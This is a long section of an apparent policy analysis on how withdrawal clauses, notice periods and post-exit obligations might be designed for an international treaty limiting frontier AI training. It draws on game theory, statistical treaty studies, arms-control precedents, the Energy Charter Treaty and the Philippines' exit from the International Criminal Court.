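Rosendorff and Milner expect a country that can absorb shocks to prefer a higher escape penalty than one whose government gives in easily to special interests. They leave the bargaining between such countries to later work. The two-state example shows that states may also disagree because one has less to fear from the other's departure.

Suppose that State A would lose 3 if State B left, while State B would lose 9 if State A left. Their gains from leaving are still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. On average, free exit gives A a net gain of 0.8 and B a net loss of 4, while an exit cost of K = 8 leaves both at 0. A therefore prefers free exit, but B can offer A something worth between 0.8 and 4 to accept the exit cost. If the losses from each other's exit added up to less than 8, B could not offer enough, and the states would keep free exit.

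K = 4 would be a poor compromise. It would improve B's net effect from −4 to −2.8 but lower A's by the same amount, from 0.8 to −0.4. A would be better off even with the full lock.

B would do better to compensate A with continuing benefits that A would lose by leaving, such as the access to AI infrastructure that Scher and colleagues suggest. If B made a single payment at signing, A would have no further reason to stay once it had the money.

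A also has the stronger position in the negotiations. In Fearon's model, the state that loses less without a deal can hold out longer and is more likely to get its way. Keeping A in the treaty matters most, since its departure would do more damage, but A has the least interest in accepting exit costs and the most power to refuse them.

### What the example leaves out

The example treats the two decisions as independent, but in practice one departure could lead to another. If B left and the benefits of membership disappeared, A would forfeit only K by leaving. With K at 4, A's chance of leaving would rise from 40 to 60 percent. A might also leave first if it expected B to go. Some environmental models make the same assumption of independence. In *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreement*, a treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, assuming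 all other countries keep to their choices.

Governments can also overestimate what they would gain by leaving. If a state overestimates its gain by 3, it would leave 30 percent of the time even with K at 8, and every one of those departures would be a mistake. This is a serious risk with AI, because nobody knows how much a lead of a few months would be worth, and the companies advising a government may profit from an optimistic estimate.

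A change of government could have a larger effect. The leaders who sign may expect to gain up to 10 from leaving, while their successors, who care less about the danger, may expect to gain up to 20. If the successors' gains are equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, an exit cost of K = 8 would fail to keep them in the agreement half the time. Setting K at 18 would keep them in but make the original leaders more hesitant to sign.

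Finally, the example assumes that imposing the exit cost does not hurt the state that imposes it. Sanctions can hurt the countries that impose them, and the remaining state must decide whether to impose them after the other has left, when punishment will not undo the harm. A government thinking of leaving may therefore see only an even chance of facing the exit cost of 8. If so, its expected cost is 4, and it leaves 40 percent of the time, as it would under the half-measure, even though the treaty promises a full lock.

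## Statistical studies of withdrawal clauses and membership

In the two-state example, a high exit cost could attract a government or deter it, depending on how much that government feared the other state's withdrawal. Researchers have looked for these effects in environmental agreements, investment treaties and the founding texts of international organisations. Most measure the difficulty of leaving by how much notice a state must give or how many years it stays bound.

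### Which treaties have strict exit terms

Long notice periods for withdrawal are rare in environmental agreements. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, coded the exit clauses of 619 such agreements from 1994 to 2014, each with at least three parties. About 2 percent, or roughly a dozen agreements, require more than 12 months' notice. About 34 percent require exactly 12 months, just over a quarter require less, and about 36 percent set no notice period. The 12-month notice period in the MIRI draft is therefore ordinary.

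Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental. As Peacock and colleagues summarise the result, longer notice periods more often accompany an "enforcement problem", in which a state gains by breaking the rules while others keep them. A limit on frontier AI would have this problem in a severe form. But the finding concerns the notice periods negotiators choose, and doesn't show whether longer notice affects who joins.

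Investment treaties offer a larger sample. In such a treaty, two states promise to protect each other's investors, who can usually bring claims against the host government before international arbitrators. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded 2,536 of these treaties and calculated how many years a state would stay bound if it tried to leave the day after ratifying. The total includes any initial term, the notice period and any survival clause, and ranges from half a year to 51 years. About 3 percent of the treaties let a state leave at any time, and 49 percent let it leave after an initial term. Another 35 percent allow exit only during set windows, and a government that misses one must wait for the next.

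The stronger state usually shapes a treaty's terms, but those terms bind both sides equally. Huikuri and Shim find that democratic states that export capital accept longer commitments when the partner is an autocracy, whose promises to investors they trust less. In their main regression, which covers 1,287 treaties, a fully democratic exporter is bound about 2.7 years longer with a fully autocratic partner than with a fully democratic one. Autocratic exporters show no such pattern. Huikuri and Shim later published the study as *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* (2025).

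This gives some support to the idea that a government will bind itself in order to bind a partner it distrusts, as Washington might with Beijing. The effect is modest, however, and a government locked into an investment treaty risks paying compensation, while one locked into an AI treaty might fear losing a race. Governments also seem to become more cautious after facing investor claims. Each earlier claim against either government is associated with a commitment about 0.23 years shorter, so ten claims would correspond to one more than two years shorter.

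*Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, examined international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014. It found that exit clauses are more common in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that require unanimity. The researchers explain these clauses as insurance for states that others can outvote. Such states want a way out if the policies turn against them, and they can refuse to join without one.

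On this reasoning, the United States and China would have less need for an easy exit under the MIRI draft's consensus rule than the other members, which would initially have no vote on the Executive Council. The draft sets the same demanding exit terms for all members.

### Does longer notice put states off?

To test this, Peacock and colleagues treated states and agreements as a network in which each signature is a link. Their model starts with the links that existed in 2004, lets states add signatures one at a time, and estimates which features best explain the network of 2014. It accounts for popular treaties tending to attract more members, and it controls for each treaty's subject and obligations and each state's power and form of government.

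The table converts their estimates into odds ratios. In the first three rows, a value above 1 means that states were more likely to join than if the agreement had required 12 months' notice. The last row compares agreements that punish violations with those that do not.

| Term in the agreement | Signing, 2004–2014 | Ratifying | Signing, 1994–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice longer than 12 months | 10.7 | 2.8 | 0.02 |
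| Notice shorter than 12 months | 0.16 | 0.63 | 1.5 (may be chance) |
| No notice period | 0.57 | 0.65 | 2.4 |
| Sanctions, suspension or expulsion for violations | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.0 (no effect) |

An odds ratio of 10.7 means that if a state had a 5 percent chance of signing an agreement with 12 months' notice, its chance of signing a similar one with longer notice would be about 36 percent. A second version of the model gives a ratio of 7.6. The ratio for ratification, the step that legally binds a state, is smaller, at 2.8.

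The effect reverses in the earlier decade. Between 1994 and 2004, the odds of signing an agreement with long notice were about one-sixtieth of the odds with 12 months' notice. Peacock and colleagues conclude that the effect has changed over time. With only about a dozen long-notice agreements, it seems at least as likely that a few popular or unpopular ones drive the estimate in each decade. The result is too unstable to show that longer notice attracts members.

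Long notice is also only a mild burden on exit. Peacock and colleagues observe that a treaty with 24 months' notice burdens a state little more than one with 12. The last row of the table is closer to the heavier devices that drafters might put in an AI treaty, such as sanctions or the loss of shared facilities. In 2004–2014, though not in the earlier decade, states were much less likely to sign agreements that punished violations. Those penalties fall on members that break the rules, so the finding is only indirect evidence about penalties for lawful exit.

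Familiar wording has a steadier effect. When a state had signed four agreements with the same notice period instead of one, its odds of signing another roughly doubled. The effect was positive in every check, including the one for 1994–2004. Peacock and colleagues suggest that the same experts advise a government on treaty after treaty, grow used to certain clauses, and confirm their earlier advice by approving those clauses again.

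An AI treaty could use this by borrowing the "supreme interests" formula, which arms control officials know well. A duty to dismantle data centres, however, would be new to everyone. Peacock and colleagues also expect habit to matter less when the stakes are high and governments study the terms closely.

### The selection problem

All these comparisons share a weakness, because negotiators choose exit clauses to suit the states they hope to attract. Consider two invented treaties, each open to 50 states. One sets up a warning system for oil spills, which 40 states would join on almost any terms. Its drafters require two years' notice, which puts off five of them, so 35 join. The other sets fishing quotas that only 20 states would accept, and its drafters require six months' notice to avoid losing any. A researcher who compared the two would see 35 members with long notice and 20 with short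 notice, and might conclude that long notice attracts 15 members, when it actually drove five away.

Statistical controls can remove some of this bias. Peacock and colleagues control for a treaty's subject and how demanding it is, but they cannot observe how eager each state was to join before it saw the exit clause. They also checked states that joined after an agreement had entered into force, since these were less likely to have written its terms. Longer notice still raised the odds of signing by a factor of about 3.9. This check only partly addresses the bias, because drafters may also write a clause with later members in mind.

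Failed negotiations leave even less evidence. Only 18.5 percent of the country pairs in Huikuri and Shim's data ever signed an investment treaty. They estimate how likely each pair was to sign one and use the estimate to correct their results. The correction adjusts for which pairs sign, but it does not show which exit terms a government rejected before talks collapsed. If Washington or Beijing refused an AI treaty because of its exit clause, the refusal would not appear in any dataset of signed treaties.

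States that refuse terms making exit costly may be the ones most likely to leave. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger gives something up by accepting such terms. If these states stay out, the members of a strict treaty will look loyal partly because the least committed states never joined. This could apply to both leading AI states, since each may expect to grow stronger through AI.

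Peacock and colleagues find no clear link between a state's power and its willingness to sign. They also count every signature equally, so an environmental agreement can count as popular in their data without the largest polluters. An AI treaty would need two particular governments to sign. Few of the treaties in these studies limit a technology that great powers are racing to build, so even an unbiased average would be a poor guide to how those two governments would react.

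### Do strict terms keep members in?

States rarely leave treaties, whatever the exit clause. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, and 572 cases in which one state left while others remained. With fewer than eight exits per thousand ratifications, it is hard to show that any particular clause prevents them.

Treaties with similar exit clauses can have different withdrawal records. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and its Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting substances, bar withdrawal for the first four years. According to Finke, no member has ever left either treaty, and their exit terms match those of the Paris Agreement on climate change, except that its bar lasts three years. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020. The exit clauses cannot explain this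 difference, which probably has more to do with the cost of the obligations and the politics around them.

An unused withdrawal clause may still have an effect. Daßler and colleagues warn that the possibility of exit may lead stronger members to moderate their demands, so that weaker members never need to leave.

Exits from investment treaties are more common, but a few governments account for most of them. Huikuri and Shim count 176 unilateral terminations between 1995 and 2021. India accounts for 75, Ecuador for 25 and Indonesia for 21, together more than two-thirds of the total. This clustering suggests that these governments turned against investment treaties in general, and that the exit terms of individual treaties did little to stop them.

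Wu (2024), in *Strategized Exit*, studied 473 investment treaties, 160 of which governments ended unilaterally. This is puzzling because unilateral exit triggers the survival clause, which usually protects existing investors for another 5 to 20 years, while ending or replacing a treaty by agreement does not. Wu argues that a government may leave in order to bargain. New investors from the partner country lose protection at once, and existing ones will lose it when the survival period ends, so the partner has a reason to negotiate a replacement. Indonesia ended its treaty with Singapore in 2016, triggering a ten-year survival clause, and the two countries signed a new treaty in 2018.

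The statistical support is thin. Wu finds that when a host country rises one place in the World Bank's ranking of business conditions, the odds that it chooses unilateral exit increase by about 7 percent in the simplest model. The regressions use only 121 to 138 observations. They compare unilateral exit with other ways of ending or changing a treaty, so they do not show whether a survival clause makes a government more likely to stay. Wu's draft is also inconsistent about whether long or short survival periods strengthen the effect, and the main regressions omit the clause's length.

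Milder obligations may do more to keep members in a treaty than making withdrawal harder. *Play the Scramble, Avoid the Backlash?* (2025) tests a similar argument on the formation, design and ending of investment treaties between 1980 and 2020. The argument is that left-wing governments avoid the most stringent obligations, and that developing countries stay satisfied with the resulting treaties for longer. An AI treaty could make little use of this if its purpose required a strict ban.

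### How other states treat a country that leaves

A state that leaves a treaty may face consequences that the treaty does not specify. Schmidt examined the first unilateral exit from each of 222 treaties, leaving out later exits because one departure makes others more likely. He compared how often the remaining members and outside states ratified new agreements with the departing state before and after it left. In the seven years after an exit, remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with that state than they otherwise would have. Ratifications by outside states showed no similar change.

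Schmidt attributes the difference to direct experience, since the members had shared the commitment and felt its loss. The effect was larger when the exit attracted more public attention. It also spread to agreements on other subjects after exits from security and economic treaties, but not after exits from human rights or environmental treaties. An AI treaty would involve both security and economic interests, so its members would probably react more strongly than average.

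The exit may have been only a symptom of relations that had already soured. If so, cooperation should have declined before the state left. A comparison with outsiders can account for changes in the departing state's general behaviour, but it cannot rule out a quarrel that involved only the members and reached a crisis at the same time.

Schmidt's main case is France, which in 1966 withdrew from the NATO agreement on the legal status of allied forces stationed in one another's countries. The other members knew France intended to leave but still reacted angrily and tried to punish it. Advance notice therefore may not prevent a state's partners from resenting its withdrawal.

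Losing about eight ratifications in every hundred would do little to deter a state that expects to win an AI race. The loss might also depend on how many states had joined the treaty. Schmidt studied treaties with several members, but if the United States and China were the only parties to an AI treaty, a state that withdrew would offend only one partner.

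## Notice periods in existing treaties and their fit for AI

Arms control treaties usually make a departing state wait three to six months. The pattern goes back to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Its withdrawal clause, recorded in Hansard (1963), lets a party leave over "extraordinary events" if it gives the others three months' notice. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty based their clause on that one and made it more demanding. A state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty must also notify the UN Security Council and name the events behind its decision.

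Finke mistakenly lists six months' notice for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article X requires three months (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). Six months is the notice period in START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons (US State Department, *START Treaty*). New START requires three months (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *New START Treaty*), as does the Biological Weapons Convention (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 1972). The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days (US State Department).

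Notice periods of a full year are less common. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice but no reasons, according to the text reproduced in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. The Paris Agreement does the same. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also requires 12 months, according to ICAN's *About the treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons*, a guide by the campaign that promoted the treaty.

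| Treaty | Notice | Other conditions on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | One year | No notice in the treaty's first year |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Extraordinary events, with reasons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Extraordinary events, with reasons |
| START (1991, expired) | Six months | Extraordinary events, with reasons |
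| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | Extraordinary events, with reasons |
| Landmine convention (1997) | Six months | Reasons; exit waits for the end of any armed conflict the state is in |
| New START (2010, expired) | Three months, or later if the notice says so | Extraordinary events, with reasons |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year | No notice in a member's first three years |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | 12 months | Extraordinary events; exit waits for the end of any armed conflict the state is in |

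None of the treaties in the table that limited weapons the great powers already held requires more than six months' notice. The Outer Space Treaty requires longer, but it bans weapons from orbit, where no state had placed them. The nuclear ban also requires longer, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft is therefore long for a treaty that would restrain the United States and China in a field where they are already competing. The main precedent for a longer period is the 1922 naval treaty, which required two years' notice.

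### What the others can do with the time

Notice gives the remaining members a chance to change the departing government's mind. After talks with the United States, North Korea halted its 1993 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it was due to take effect. It announced its exit again in January 2003. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) records its argument that it owed no new notice because it had already served nearly all of the required period. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported the country to the Security Council a month later, but the treaty's members never issued a statement on whether the withdrawal was valid. An AI treaty could prevent this dispute with one sentence requiring a state that revokes its notice to serve the full period if it gives notice again.

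The United States used the notice period differently when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. In February it gave six months' notice and offered to stay if Russia destroyed missiles that Washington considered illegal. It suspended its own obligations the same day, citing the Russian breach. Russia did not change course during the six months, when the United States was already acting as though it had left. Russia later suspended New START without using that treaty's three-month exit, a dispute that *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* covers. In both cases, suspension let a country set aside its obligations without waiting out the notice period. An AI treaty would need to specify whether a member may suspend it, and on what evidence.

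The first American exit from the Paris Agreement shows that notice rules can delay a withdrawal until the government that sought it has been voted out. President Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, but Article 28 barred any notice until three years after the agreement came into force on 4 November 2016. The United States gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first day it could, and left a year later, the day after Trump lost the election. His successor rejoined within weeks of taking office, so the country was outside the agreement for 107 days.

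This worked because three years of waiting and one year of notice add up to an American presidential term. The initial three-year wait did not apply to the second withdrawal, so Trump notified the UN in January 2025 and the exit took effect in January 2026, with three years of his term left. If the notice period is 12 months, a new American president can revoke a predecessor's notice only if the predecessor gave it in the last year of a term. If the period is four months, the predecessor must have given notice in the last four months. In an AI treaty, the chance of reversal would also be uneven, since China has no contested elections that could bring in a government with a different view.

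The delay also did not keep American climate policy in line with the Paris Agreement. The administration spent the waiting period dismantling domestic climate rules. Dismantling them was easier than breaking an inspected limit on AI training would be, because the Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target. Still, a government that has announced its withdrawal from an AI agreement may comply only where inspectors can check.

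### Leaving the landmine ban

Five countries that border Russia or Belarus left the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines, all citing the threat from Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, and their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. None reversed its decision during the six-month notice period, and the other members had little to offer because they could not remove that threat.

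Ukraine could not leave the Ottawa Convention on landmines because it was already at war. Under Article 20, a state engaged in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period expires remains a member until the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the convention instead, although the text does not provide for suspension. The rule kept Ukraine formally in the convention but did not secure its compliance.

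The rule also gives a state that expects an invasion a reason to withdraw at the first serious sign of danger, because it cannot withdraw once fighting starts. An AI treaty that blocked exit during a crisis would create the same incentive. Governments might give notice during a period of tension that would otherwise have passed, and their rivals would take the notice as a sign that those governments were about to race.

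Anti-personnel mines are cheap and familiar, and a country that lays them on its own border has little effect on its neighbours' defences. Withdrawal from an AI treaty would affect the other members far more, so they would have a stronger reason to respond and perhaps more to offer. Withdrawals from the landmine treaty are therefore better evidence of how a frightened government behaves than of how the other members of an AI treaty would respond.

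### Four months or twelve

Finke bases his four-month notice period on the time an outside state would need to build a data centre for a training run at the treaty's limit, once it had the chips. He assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. He cites two construction times, 12 months for the fastest planned data centre and about four months for the fastest completed one, and uses the shorter because members must be ready for the quickest rival. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's sample, so about a quarter of them have shorter notice periods.

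The logic holds if training takes about as long for everyone. Suppose a run takes six months, and a member that already has a suitable data centre gives notice on the day the outsider starts building. The table shows when each would have a new model.

| Outsider's construction time | Outsider matches the treaty's limit | Member exceeds the limit, four months' notice | Member exceeds the limit, 12 months' notice |
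|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | Month 10 | Month 10 | Month 18 |
| 12 months | Month 18 | Month 10 | Month 18 |

A notice period equal to the outsider's construction time lets the member finish a larger model just as the outsider catches up. A twelve-month period would be right if the outsider needed a year to build, but it would be eight months too long if the outsider needed only four months.

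The margin is small, however. A member that took two months to discover the construction site and decide to leave would finish two months later. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably track or prevent the growth of an outsider's computing power, and that construction times stay as they are, though he notes they could shorten if it became easier to build a data centre at the smallest scale the treaty restricts. But if members could reliably track chip shipments, they could give notice before construction began, and a longer notice period would do them less harm.

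Finke's four-month figure protects the departing state but would give the remaining members very little time to respond. The 12 months in the draft by Scher and colleagues serve those members, and seem long enough to physically remove or disable the departing state's chips. For comparison, the Biological Weapons Convention gave members nine months from its entry into force to destroy all their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. Both notice periods suit their purposes, but a treaty can have only one of them unless it distinguishes between reasons for leaving.

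### How far AI can move while the clock runs

A three-month notice period was short in 1968 compared with the years it took to build a new weapon, but AI changes faster. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with 50 percent success, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version that requires 80 percent success.

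If the length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(months ÷ 4). The table shows the growth over common notice periods at that rate and at rates close to METR's two.

| Notice period | Doubling every three months | Every four months | Every six and a half months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Four months | 2.5 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
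| Six months | 4.0 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 8.0 times | 3.6 times |

On the middle estimate, if models can handle a 16-hour task when a state gives notice, they could handle one of about 27 hours three months later and one of 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, after a year. A state with a 12-month notice period would therefore face a very different AI field from the one it considered when it decided to leave.

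These figures describe companies that can train models without treaty limits. The models of an AI treaty's members should improve much more slowly while its limits hold. The table is closer to what an unrestrained non-member, or a member that cheated successfully, could gain over the same months if it had enough chips to keep up with the trend.

METR's task-length measure relies mainly on software tasks with results that a computer can check, and it counts a model as successful even if it fails half the time. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that range. A model that can complete tasks eight times longer is also not necessarily eight times more dangerous. It might gain a decisive skill, such as breaking into well-defended networks, with a small increase in task length, or gain nothing of military value from a large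 one. The arithmetic is a reason not to copy the notice periods of the 1960s without thought, but it cannot determine how many months an AI agreement should require.

### Why neither length is comfortable

Three or four months is too short for most responses. Governments would have to agree on what the departure meant, negotiate sanctions and get them through their own legislatures. A member without a spare data centre could hardly build one in time, since the fastest recorded build took four months. The departing state could have finished its planning before it gave notice.

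A year's notice gives the other members time, but it holds the departing state under limits that it may have good reason to escape. In some emergencies, the limits can be lifted sooner. If an outsider is catching up, all the members face the same danger and can agree to release one another at once, which the Vienna Convention permits at any time. If another member is cheating, the injured states can suspend the treaty for breach, though they must normally wait three months for objections except in cases of "special urgency". Early release is harder when the other members do not share the emergency, such as when a state fears attack from a fellow member or that member's ally, because their consent would be difficult to obtain. The landmine withdrawals were of this kind.

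A longer notice period also gives a government more to gain from preparing in secret before it gives notice. It can design a training run, choose sites and recruit staff, and much of that work would look like ordinary business. A government that thinks it cannot accept the delay may ignore the notice rule, as Ukraine in effect did, or remain a member and cheat. A notice period longer than governments will tolerate therefore gives the other parties less warning. The statistical studies offer little guidance on what that limit is, because their estimates of how notice affects membership reverse from one decade to the next.

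### Freezing the race during notice

Negotiators could restrict what a departing state does during the notice period rather than simply lengthening it. The agreement's ordinary limits already apply until exit, but the state can lawfully prepare to leave while obeying them. A freeze would stop it from building data centres, importing chips, starting training runs that were previously allowed, or refitting its machines for larger runs.

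Scher and colleagues describe a feature of AI training that would make part of this easy to check. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a cluster wired with slow cables can serve customers but cannot efficiently train a frontier model. A treaty could require a departing state to keep its large clusters on slow cables until the day it left, and inspectors could confirm this by looking at the wiring. The state would have to rewire after leaving, which would add to its breakout time. New training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken the safeguard.

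Article 4 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) requires a nuclear-armed state that joins to take its weapons out of operation immediately and, within 60 days, to submit a plan for destroying them. An exit clause could follow the same order, requiring the freeze on the first day and leaving slower tasks for later. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the sequence is untried.

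Inspections could intensify automatically when a state gave notice of withdrawal. The MIRI draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, and only a consensus of the Executive Council can change the cap, so the United States or China could block a change while withdrawing. A better text would lift the cap on the day notice arrived. The draft already allows stricter monitoring for some clusters than for others, and drafters could make the strictest level compulsory for every large cluster in a departing state. They could also pause the notice period whenever the state refused access, so that a month of obstruction would delay its lawful exit by a month.

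A freeze burdens a state facing a shared or genuine emergency as much as a state that wants to race. An exception for emergencies would have to require the other parties' consent, because any state that wanted to race could also claim an emergency.

### Matching notice to breakout time

The length of the notice could depend on the departing state's breakout time. Suppose the members want at least 12 months between the first warning and the first forbidden model, and a training run takes six months. A state with a ready data centre would have to give six months' notice. A state with chips but no building would need at least ten months after exit, four to build and six to train, so two months' notice would be enough if a freeze stopped it from building during the notice period. Without the freeze, it could build during that period and would also have to give six months' notice.

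These periods would need regular revision. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, then after one year the six-month run would take two months, and the state with the ready data centre would have to give ten months' notice. The MIRI draft sets reviews three years apart. After three years, the same run would take about a week, and notice would have to cover nearly all of the 12 months. Limits on research should slow this decline, but no one knows by how much.

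The scheme requires the longest notice from the United States and China, which have the most chips. They may object to harsher terms than smaller members face, and each would have an incentive to understate its readiness to break out. A uniform period based on the fastest plausible breakout would be simpler and would avoid disputes over estimates, but it would hold small states longer than the danger requires.

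A long notice period would not by itself prevent the first state to leave from gaining a head start. If State A gives notice on 1 January and State B takes two months to decide to follow, State A can start a six-month training run two months before State B, however long the notice period is.

| Notice period | A finishes its run | B finishes its run |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1 November | 1 January |
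| 12 months | 1 July of the next year | 1 September of the next year |

B finishes two months behind in both cases because the delay comes from B's own decision. New START avoided this problem, since one party's notice ended the treaty for both on the same date. A treaty with more members could let any of them leave on the date set by the first notice. B could then spend the whole notice period trying to persuade A to stay, without losing ground if it failed. The clause would make a general collapse easier, since every member could leave at once, but it would remove one of the main rewards for leaving first.

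## Obligations that continue after a state has left

When a notice period ends, a former member owes the other members only the obligations that the treaty or the general law of treaties keeps in force. It may still be liable for what it did as a member, and it may have continuing duties that restrict what it does after leaving.

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty almost always remains liable for its past acts, and some treaties provide for this explicitly. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, Helfer notes, a departing state must still meet the financial and contractual obligations it incurred as a member. The United Kingdom's payments to the European Union after Brexit rest on a similar idea. When Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights, the Inter-American Commission held that it could still hear complaints about earlier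 acts, even if their effects appeared only after the exit.

Duties that continue after withdrawal are rare because negotiators have to write them into the treaty. The main exception is investment treaties, which have survival clauses. Arms control treaties have nothing similar. The chemical weapons and landmine conventions provide only that withdrawal does not affect a state's duties under other international law.

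An AI treaty would need continuing duties more than most treaties do, because holding a state liable for a secret training run it carried out as a member does nothing to stop it from training openly after it leaves. The MIRI draft tries to avoid this problem by making a state give up its chips before it leaves, but a treaty that let a departing state keep them would have to rely on duties that continue after withdrawal.

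### Twenty more years under the Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investments in energy. Under Article 47(3), investments that exist when a member's withdrawal takes effect keep that protection for 20 years. Under Article 26, an investor can take a government to international arbitration without asking its own government to act.

Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty on 1 January 2016, but the treaty's survival clause protects existing investments in Italy until the start of 2036. After the exit, some solar investors filed claims over subsidy cuts that Italy had made as a member. Those claims concerned past acts, but the investors still needed the survival clause because it preserved their right to go to arbitration.

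A few weeks after leaving, Italy refused Rockhopper, a British oil company, a permit to develop an oil field in the Adriatic. Italy's ban on new drilling within 12 nautical miles of the coast had taken effect on the day it left. Rockhopper began arbitration in 2017, and in 2022 the arbitrators awarded it about €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in June 2025 because of a problem with one arbitrator's appointment, unrelated to the survival clause. Rockhopper was free to bring the claim again.

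Other governments have since accepted the same 20 years. The United Kingdom's exit took effect in April 2025, and Aceris Law, a law firm, dates the European Union's to 28 June 2025. According to another firm, Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2025), the EU and many of its members left because the treaty's protection of gas fields, oil fields and pipelines might obstruct their climate policies. Their existing fossil fuel investors can still rely on that protection until the 2040s, unless the governments find a way to remove it.

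The European Commission first tried reform, proposing to cut the period to ten years for old investments and nine months for new projects, Euronews (2023) reported. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in June 2022, but it collapsed as opposition grew among member states. The proposal would also have barred claims by EU investors against EU governments, which by one estimate made up almost 75 percent of all cases.

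EU governments then turned to an agreement among themselves. They signed a declaration in June 2024, according to Belgium's foreign ministry, and the Council of the European Union's *Full Powers and Date for the signing of the Agreement* (2026) set 18 February 2026 as the signing date. In the text, published in Transnational Dispute Management's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), the parties declare that Article 26 "cannot and never could" support a claim by an EU investor against an EU government, so the survival clause, Article 47(3), had no such claims to extend. The agreement does not amend Article 47(3), and it enters into force 30 days after a second party ratifies it.

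Some arbitrators and judges may not accept a declaration that a right never existed. Many arbitrators have rejected the same argument from EU governments, and an investor with an award can ask courts outside the EU to seize a state's commercial property. In a recital, the Council of the European Union cites the danger of awards circulating in other countries' legal systems as a reason for the agreement. The agreement also doesn't affect investors from outside the EU, which would now include a British company like Rockhopper.

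The clause has been hard to escape because investors enforce it, and they have money at stake and can sue without a government's permission. Italy could not have ended Rockhopper's claim by offering the British government a better trade deal. In an AI treaty, the other member governments would hold the rights and could waive them. They could then release a former member that had behaved well, but a former member could also bargain its way out.

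### The Philippines and the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute established the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and crimes against humanity. Under Article 127, withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. The state must still cooperate with investigations that began before it left, and its exit does not affect "any matter which was already under consideration by the Court".

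The Philippines joined the International Criminal Court (ICC) on 1 November 2011. On 8 February 2018 the court's prosecutor announced a preliminary examination of killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs, to decide whether to investigate. Thirty-seven days later the government gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect on 17 March 2019. In May 2021, more than two years after the exit, the prosecutor asked the judges to authorise a full investigation. Philippine authorities arrested Duterte in March 2025 and had surrendered him to the court by 12 March.

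Rodrigo Duterte's lawyers argued that the court can act only if the state concerned is a member when an investigation opens, and that the one-year notice period gives the prosecutor enough time to open one. The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026), issued on 22 April, partly accepted the first argument. It held that the state must normally be a member when the court exercises its jurisdiction, but that Article 127 makes an exception for matters already under consideration. A majority of the five judges held that a preliminary examination counts as such a matter, with Judge Lordkipanidze dissenting on that point.

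Under the ruling, Article 127 would not have supported the case if the prosecutor had opened her examination even a day after the exit took effect, although the alleged crimes would have been the same. The judges reasoned that a right to withdraw would mean little if the court could exercise jurisdiction indefinitely. They also held that letting a state escape by giving notice once it learned of an inquiry would defeat the statute's purpose.

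A day after the ruling, another panel confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity against Duterte, according to the ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026). His trial opened on 30 November. The charges cover 84 murders and two attempted murders from his time as mayor and president, according to ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026). He denies authorising unlawful killings.

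The ICC has no police, so the surviving obligation depended on the Philippine government. By 2025 Duterte was out of office, and his family had fallen out with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Officials relied on a 2009 Philippine law that allows the authorities to surrender suspects to an international court, which the withdrawal had not repealed. The Philippine Supreme Court had also said in 2021 that the country still had to accept the ICC's jurisdiction over its years of membership (Ochoa 2026, *A Not So Clean Break*).

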